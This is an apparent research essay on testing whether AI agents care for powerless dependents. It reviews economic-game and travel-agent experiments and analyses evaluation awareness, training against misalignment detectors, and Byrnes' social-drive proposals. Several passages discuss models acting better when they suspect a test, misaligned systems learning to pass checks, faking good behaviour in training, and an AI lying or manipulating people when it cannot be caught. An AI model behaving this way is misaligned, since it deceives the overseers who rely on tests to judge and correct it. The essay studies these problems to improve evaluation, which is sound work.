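| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 53.8% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models differ in their basic social tendencies. They call the top three models in the table "Adaptive Egoists", meaning models that put themselves first but can respond to social norms, and the bottom three "Altruistic Optimizers".

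The percentages may be weak evidence because they include moves that benefited others without any loss to the agent, and some seem to be based on very few moves. Without the board, 53.8% of Gemini's moves were altruistic and 38.5% benefited both the agent and the group, which would match 7 and 5 moves out of 13. The fall in DeepSeek-V3.1's share also doesn't fit the simple explanation that communication makes agents kinder.

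The instructions told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and everyone's total. An agent that moved to benefit others may therefore have been following those instructions. The agents were also equals and could see some of one another's past decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how agents treat powerless dependents.

### When nobody else will find out

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ruling out repayment, observation and punishment together. In its donation game, a donor can give up *c* to provide another agent with a larger benefit *b*. The two never meet again, and in the next round each switches roles and gets a new partner. In one version, only the recipient learns what the donor did. In another, the recipient can broadcast a comment about the donor to the whole community.

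Without gossip, a selfish agent should never give. With gossip, selfish agents can sustain giving if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, where γ is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round relative to one now. The ratio *c*/*b* also appears in Nowak's rules.

The prompt told the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff. Without gossip, agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 or LLaMA 4 Maverick never gave, while those running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and those running GPT-4o Mini 36%. Gossip increased cooperation. Models built for extended reasoning followed the incentives more closely, tending to give when a good reputation would raise their payoff and to refuse otherwise.

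The agents had instructions to be selfish, so their refusals don't show that these models lack concern. GPT-4o Mini often gave anyway. Zhu and colleagues regard such giving as a failure to act on the incentives, which is plausible for a small model, but the giving could also come from a habit of helping that the instructions did not fully suppress.

Two other experiments varied what models were told about observation, but neither measured giving. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. They told some groups that human researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, others that an automated system was, and others that nobody was.

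Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured how much the variety of words increased between the first and last rounds. It rose by 24.9% when agents were told that university researchers were monitoring them, by 22.2% when told that the monitoring was automated, and by 17.7% when told that researchers were only an audience. They conclude that human monitoring has a stronger effect than automated monitoring, but the gap is small given that each group had only 20 debates. Messages were also longer in the audience condition. A sentence about observers can evidently change how a model writes, though it may not change whether the model helps anyone.

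*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a simpler manipulation to study whether models go along with a group. One sentence tells a model either that the other members will see its vote or that the ballot is secret. Researchers could add a similar sentence to a dictator game.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the recipient's power. Zhang and colleagues used both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, but they were testing their internal adjustment. It is therefore unclear whether language models offer more to a powerless recipient than to a weak one, as people did in Handgraaf and colleagues' experiment.

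### Animals and a travel agent

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models acting as travel agents would avoid harming animals, which cannot repay them, report them or take revenge. Each model could search a fixed list of activities and buy tickets for a user who never mentioned animal welfare. In one scenario, the user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the seven options included a bullfight and a flamenco show.

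In each of the 13 scenarios, the option that best matched the request involved harm to animals. The researchers made 52 prompts from these scenarios by swapping prices and ratings and reversing the order of the options, and ran each prompt three times per model.

Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the harmful options 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did so between 19% and 40% of the time. Random choice would score 65%, but it is a misleading baseline because an agent that only tried to match the request would book the harmful option nearly every time and score close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a score below 65% reflects both disregard for animals and an effort to give users what they asked for. A score of 19% could therefore still reflect a little concern for animals, or just imperfect matching.

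The researchers then changed the system prompt so that the agent worked for a company whose brand favours experiences that are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48, and reached 94% for Claude Opus 4.8. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about animal welfare but do not do so by default. They also note that some of the increase may come from following instructions. An agent that only wanted to please its employer would change in the same way, because its employer would now disapprove of bullfights.

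The models treated similar animals very differently. On average, they avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when users wanted to swim with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when users wanted to visit a marine park in Orlando and 2% when they wanted a camel ride in Morocco. The models' choices correlated fairly well with how much of the public discussion of each activity concerned its effect on animals, as estimated from web searches, news articles and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model may protect animals whose treatment people already complain about and neglect others in equal need.

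### Which channels the experiments closed

The table shows which channels were open in the situation each model was given. It leaves out the researchers, who could read everything.

| Experiment | Repayment | Observation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator games (Einwiller and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Tak and colleagues) | Closed | Not tested | Closed |
| Simulated city (Li and colleagues) | Open | Open | Not tested |
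| Donation game without gossip (Zhu and colleagues) | Closed | Only the recipient sees | Closed |
| Donation game with gossip (Zhu and colleagues) | Open through others | Open | Open through others |
| Travel agent (Brazilek and colleagues) | Closed for the animals, open for the user | Open to the user | Closed for the animals, open for the user |

The donation game without gossip rules out repayment, punishment and observation by third parties within the game, because a recipient who sees a refusal can't tell anyone or meet the donor again. No experiment in the table also gave the model reason to believe that its developer would never know what it did.

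In most of these experiments, the model's choices probably had no consequences for it. The researchers tested finished models and did not retrain them on the results, but the models had no way to confirm this. Published transcripts could also be used to train later models, which would then learn from how people judged the earlier ones.

These experiments also can't measure extinction through further training, because they used finished models. But the agents in the donation game and the simulated city remembered earlier rounds, so researchers could use similar agents to see whether giving declines within a long session.

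### The model has read about the game

Economists have written about the dictator game for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of how people play it and how others judge them. The model may give half because decent participants do so in those descriptions. Tak and colleagues found that most of their models rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often when "sad" or "disgusted", as people do, and they suspect that descriptions of this effect in the training data may be responsible.

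Changing the names and amounts doesn't necessarily help, because a model can recognise the structure. Researchers could use less familiar situations, such as the travel bookings, but the results there also seemed to follow public discussion. Cannell's simbox would avoid the problem only for agents that had not learned from human text.

### Its stake is usually fictional

A person who gives away $5 has $5 less to spend, but a model that types "I give $5" loses nothing. Even a tiny λ or a mild preference for sounding kind is therefore enough to produce a gift.

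Tak and colleagues' results on buying and selling suggest that models may not treat such money as their own. Qwen3-4B would pay an average of $7.89 for items such as a mug but sell them for $5.17, so it would lose money if it bought and resold them at those prices. People usually ask more for an item than they would pay for it. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful may have made the model default to fair prices.

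Tokens are a more realistic payment only if the model can use them for something it wants. Johnson and Obradovich usefully checked that a model takes more when it can, but the model might do so merely because a larger number looks like the right answer.

Failing at a task may be a more meaningful sacrifice for a language model, since developers train models to complete tasks well. The travel agent had to meet the user's request less closely to spare an animal. This is closer to the strong robot's choice between delivering parts and rescuing the weaker robot, but the user also loses something, so an agent that refuses to spare the animal may be acting out of loyalty to the user.

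### Saying that nobody is watching

Researchers can tell a model that no one will see its choice, but ordinary users rarely say this. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is a test, and that this assurance appears in one test in 10 but only one ordinary conversation in 10,000. Among 1,000,000 conversations, it would appear in 1,000 tests and 99 ordinary conversations. A model given this assurance should therefore raise its estimate that it is in a test from 1% to about 91%.

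Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate at which one model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that such awareness made covert misbehaviour less common. If it also makes helping more common, a model could look more caring in a test than it would be elsewhere.

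Brazilek and colleagues searched 3,120 transcripts of their AI travel agents for signs of evaluation awareness and found no evidence that it had affected the results. This makes it less likely that the models were trying to look good for researchers, and their low scores also make that hard to believe. But a search of transcripts can miss awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

A model's response to the assurance is therefore hard to interpret. If it gives as much as before, it may care about the recipient, or it may not believe the assurance. If it gives less, the promise of secrecy probably mattered, but the wording may also have suggested that stinginess was expected. Double-blind instructions raise the same problem in experiments with people.

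### Agents in ordinary use

Studying deployed agents would avoid some of these problems, because their choices have real effects and nobody has staged the situation. But no published observation of a deployed agent appears to meet the conditions for a sealed test. The people affected can usually complain, stop using the service or go to court, and the company that runs the agent can often inspect its records.

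Animals have no such recourse, but the agents Brazilek and colleagues tested chose from a fixed database and made no real bookings. A company that runs an AI travel agent could count how often the agent books attractions that harm animals for customers who never mention animals, and how often it does so when a harmless option fits the request equally well.

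## What a passed or failed test says about motive

A robot that lifts another out of a pit, when the other cannot repay, observe or punish it, may care about the other robot, or it may have a selfish reason that the test's designers missed. The rescue is stronger evidence of care if a selfish robot would rarely have done the same.

Suppose a test includes 100 caring helpers and 100 secretly self-interested ones, and its designers can't tell them apart. Caring helpers rescue the dependent, and so pass, 95% of the time. If flaws in the test let self-interested helpers suspect that they could still benefit from helping, they pass 40% of the time. Of the 135 helpers that pass, 95 are caring, so a helper that passes has about a 70% chance of being caring. If fixing some of those flaws cuts the self-interested helpers' pass rate to 5%, only 100 helpers pass, and the chance rises to 95%.

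| Self-interested helpers that pass | Chance of care after a pass | Chance of care after a failure | Chance of care after a pass if only 1 helper in 10 cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 68% |

If caring and selfish helpers are equally common, sealing the test better against repayment, observation and punishment makes a pass much stronger evidence of caring but hardly changes what a failure means. If caring helpers are rare, a helper that passes even a well-sealed test still has about a one-in-three chance of being selfish.

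Designers of a gridworld can estimate the 5% by rewarding agents only for their own points during training and counting their rescues. For people and language models, the figure is largely a guess, because researchers have no group of people known to be selfish, and a language model told to act selfishly may not behave like one that is selfish.

Repeating the test may not help either. If each self-interested helper had a fresh 40% chance of helping every time, five passes in a row would raise the chance of care to almost 99%. But suppose 40% of self-interested helpers suspect that somebody is keeping a record and always help, while the rest never do. All the suspicious ones would pass five times, but only 77% of caring helpers would, because each has a 5% chance of failing any given test. The chance of care after five passes is then 66%, slightly lower than after one. Evaluation awareness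 could produce this pattern in a language model, since a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again.

### Imagined approval passes too

If we add 100 helpers that act for imagined approval and also rescue the dependent 95% of the time, 195 helpers pass the well-sealed test, and just under half of them care. Perfect sealing would remove the last 5 self-interested helpers but none of the 95 that want approval, so the chance that a passing helper cares would rise only to one half.

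The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that belief in an all-knowing God causes a similar problem in human experiments. In the experiment with the lonely student Janet, sealed envelopes could hide a refusal from Janet and the professor, but participants might still believe that God knew. If they expected God to punish neglect, especially of people who arouse their empathy, they would behave just as Batson's hypothesis predicts. Researchers have not systematically tested this explanation.

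To separate care from a desire for imagined approval, designers need a choice that the two kinds of helper would make differently, such as whether to call the third robot that can do the lifting. Suppose that 90% of caring helpers call it, compared with 30% of those that like to picture themselves as rescuers and 5% of self-interested ones. Then about 75% of the helpers that pass the sealed test and make the call would be caring. But if the imagined audience admires anyone who gets the trapped robot out efficiently, helpers that want approval will call as often as caring ones, and designers won't be able to tell them apart by this choice.

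### Reasons for failing

A helper that drives past the pit may not care. It may also not know that the other robot needs help, or be paying attention to something else. The rescue may cost it more than λ*b*, or it may have a competing duty, such as delivering a battery to a robot that is about to shut down.

If caring helpers often make mistakes like these, failing the test is weaker evidence of indifference. Suppose 30% of caring helpers misread the dependent's battery gauge and drive on. Then about 33 of the 100 caring helpers fail the well-sealed test, along with 95 of the self-interested ones. The chance that a helper who fails is a caring one is then 26%, compared with 5% when caring helpers always understand the need.

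In a 1983 study, Batson's group told students that taking another person's place would mean electric shocks at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". With shocks this strong, even students who reported considerable empathy tended to help less when escape was easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these students may still have cared about the other person, but wanted even more to avoid the pain.

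A helper that fails the test may still care but find the sacrifice too great, though this explanation could excuse almost any failure. Designers can test it by predicting how small the sacrifice must be for help to return, then reducing it to that level. If the helper understands the need and still drives past when a rescue requires almost no sacrifice, indifference becomes the likelier explanation.

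The robot in the pit is equally badly off whether the helper was confused or indifferent. The designers still need to know which it was, because they would fix confusion with a better gauge and indifference with a different reward function.

### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose a helper rescues the dependent in all of 300 independent runs. A helper that neglected dependents 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this. The designers can therefore rule out neglect rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but a system with a 1% rate would still neglect about 10,000 dependents in a million such decisions. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs without neglect.

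The runs also have to be independent. If a frozen policy always takes the same action in the same grid, running it 300 times gives the designers only one observation. The same problem arises if they test 10 agents 30 times each to estimate how often a training method produces an agent that neglects dependents. If each agent is consistent, they have only 10 observations of the method. Even if all 10 agents help every time, the method could still produce a neglectful agent up to 26% of the time.

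The limit applies only to the mix of situations that the designers sampled. A helper that always neglects dependents in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 runs would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs. Some situations are also too dangerous to sample, such as giving an AI system permanent power over real people.

Designers can't test every situation that matters, so counting rescues is not enough. They also need to know why a helper helps in order to predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested.

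### Selecting and training on the test

All these figures assume that nobody has used the test to shape the helpers. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why this matters with a developer who has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change inside any system could reverse its result.

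Suppose the developer tests each system only after training and discards those that fail. Out of every 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises systems during training for failing the test, misaligned systems can learn to pass while staying misaligned. The chance that a passing system is aligned then probably falls back to 10%, though this figure is an intuition, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

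The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If you stop people in the street and ask them to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if you advertise the phrase and the prize on a poster, the first person to walk past can look up the translation.

A helper trained in the sealed condition could similarly learn only to rescue grey robots from pits. If this training raised the self-interested helpers' pass rate from 5% to 90%, a pass would raise the chance that a helper cares from 50% to only 51%.

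Discarding systems that fail is safer than training on their failures, but it can still weaken the test. The 50% figure assumes that each idea has an independent chance of working, and a commenter on the post objects that many ideas may work or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. A system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if none of the ideas work, so the system that passes has only about a 35% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the chance is about 21%, because nine failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. Designers should therefore report how many helpers they discarded.

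*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment. Some are better to train on and others to hold back for testing, and developers' ability to measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training. Designers of helpers could train on everyday cooperation and save sealed conditions, escape options and unfamiliar dependents for the final tests. They would need new versions of these tests whenever they changed the training in response to the results.

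### Whether care has to be pure

Philosophers usually define altruism by what a person ultimately wants, as Batson and Shaw do. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson hold that altruism is real if people sometimes want another's welfare for its own sake, even if they also have many selfish desires.

Sober and Wilson also argued that evolution makes such altruism likely. Stich criticised their argument in 2007 and Schulz responded in 2011, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. In *Altruism* (2010), Stich, Doris and Roedder found the evolutionary arguments on both sides unconvincing and had more hope for social psychology. They credited Batson's group with showing that experiments can advance the debate.

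They also think the line between egoism and altruism is somewhat vague. For example, a person may want to be the one who relieves her friend's suffering, a desire that is partly about the friend and partly about herself. The third robot could reveal such a desire in a helper, but the designers would still have to decide whether to call it care.

Piccinini and Schulz (2019) also consider where a desire came from. If someone wants others to do well only because rewards taught her to, they call her a "non-classical" altruist, since she has the desire only because it benefited her. Yoshida and Man's Possessor is harder to classify by this standard, because its concern was built in but it learned from reward to pass food.

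Some motives are neither selfish nor altruistic. A person may help out of duty, to comply with a norm, or from habit. Batson acknowledged in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence for or against people upholding moral principles as an ultimate goal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's assessment, his case for altruism is compelling but inconclusive, because ruling out selfish motives doesn't establish altruism. Likewise, a helper that passes a perfectly sealed test may still be acting from one of these other motives.

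Reliable help may matter more to the dependent than the motive behind it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar argument that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever it actually gets an opportunity to go rogue. According to the essay, some concerns remain, since an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its principles happen to allow, or it might fake good behaviour during training.

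This is a reasonable standard for safety, but designers can't check it directly in the situations where an AI could do the most harm. They still have to consider the AI's motives to judge whether it would keep helping there.

### Byrnes on giving AI human-like drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what might happen if programmers gave a powerful AGI both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. An AI with a strong Sympathy Reward should do well in a sealed condition with no escape option, because the dependent's relief would be rewarding in itself. But Byrnes expects that sympathy alone would lead a powerful AI to maximise pleasure ruthlessly, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. A high λ is therefore not enough to make an AI safe, because the AI may be badly wrong about what welfare is.

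He thinks Approval Reward counteracts this in people, because it makes them proud of respecting others' wishes. But an AI that wanted to be admired might brainwash people into adoring it.

Byrnes writes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about whether good conduct would survive a large gap in power. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A sufficiently capable AI, the pessimist argues, could think of lies it had no chance of getting caught in, and then nothing would stop it from lying.

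The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he disagrees with them in public. So he seems to be protecting his view of himself as honest. People also care about the judgment of Jesus or of a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed.

The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power tend to behave badly, so pride may sometimes need support from others who could catch them doing so. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, as someone who stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power. One politician is weak evidence, and the optimist admits that Lee's power wasn't absolute. If the pessimist is right, a proud helper could pass a short sealed test but fail a long one.

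How an AI comes to take pride in helping may matter too. It might adopt the values of people it admires, or it might first enjoy something for its own sake and then admire anyone who shares that taste, including itself. Byrnes distrusts the first route because an AI can win approval by seeming honest, which he thinks is easier to learn than being honest. A helper that had only learned to seem kind should do worse when nobody can see it, so a sealed condition would be a good way to detect such a helper.

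Byrnes also worries about which beings the drives would cover. An AI could be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears. Nobody knows how strong the drives should be, either. Very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive, so the optimist infers that some strength in between should work. Estimating λ in weak agents might narrow the range, if the results carried over to stronger ones.

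Byrnes would also give the AI an unusually strong love of truth. The AI would enjoy working out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and would tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

### Looking inside the helper

Examining the helper's internal workings may let designers tell whether it is motivated by care or by imagined approval. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans towards letting an AI watch many videos of people, so that it forms concepts of human emotions as it learns to predict what people will do. Programmers would then find and label those concepts.

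Byrnes wants the labels for building the AI's social drives, but designers could also use them in a test. They could suppress the helper's concept of being admired, or its concept of the dependent's suffering, and see whether it still makes the rescue. Sanyal did something similar when he disabled the coupling in his controller, but he had built it himself and knew where to find it.

Suppose that suppressing the concept of admiration stops 80% of helpers that want approval from rescuing dependents, but only 10% of caring ones. If a helper still rescues dependents after the suppression, the probability that it cares rises from 50% to about 82%. This assumes that the designers have labelled the concept correctly and that the helper doesn't also represent admiration elsewhere. If the designers trained helpers to pass this inspection, it would lose its value, as a behavioural test would.

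Internal evidence may also fail to persuade anyone else, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Redwood adds that such evidence could still help people understand why an action was so bad, and that developers could use a reliable detector to study how to prevent misalignment. People who believed the evidence could also change their own plans.

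Redwood Research also warns that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned. If designers search thousands of situations until they find one where the helper neglects a dependent, that failure is weak evidence of indifference. Evidence about the helper's internal workings could make the search more specific. If its rescues seem to depend on its concept of admiration, designers can build a situation in which the admired action leaves the dependent worse off, and see which action the helper chooses.
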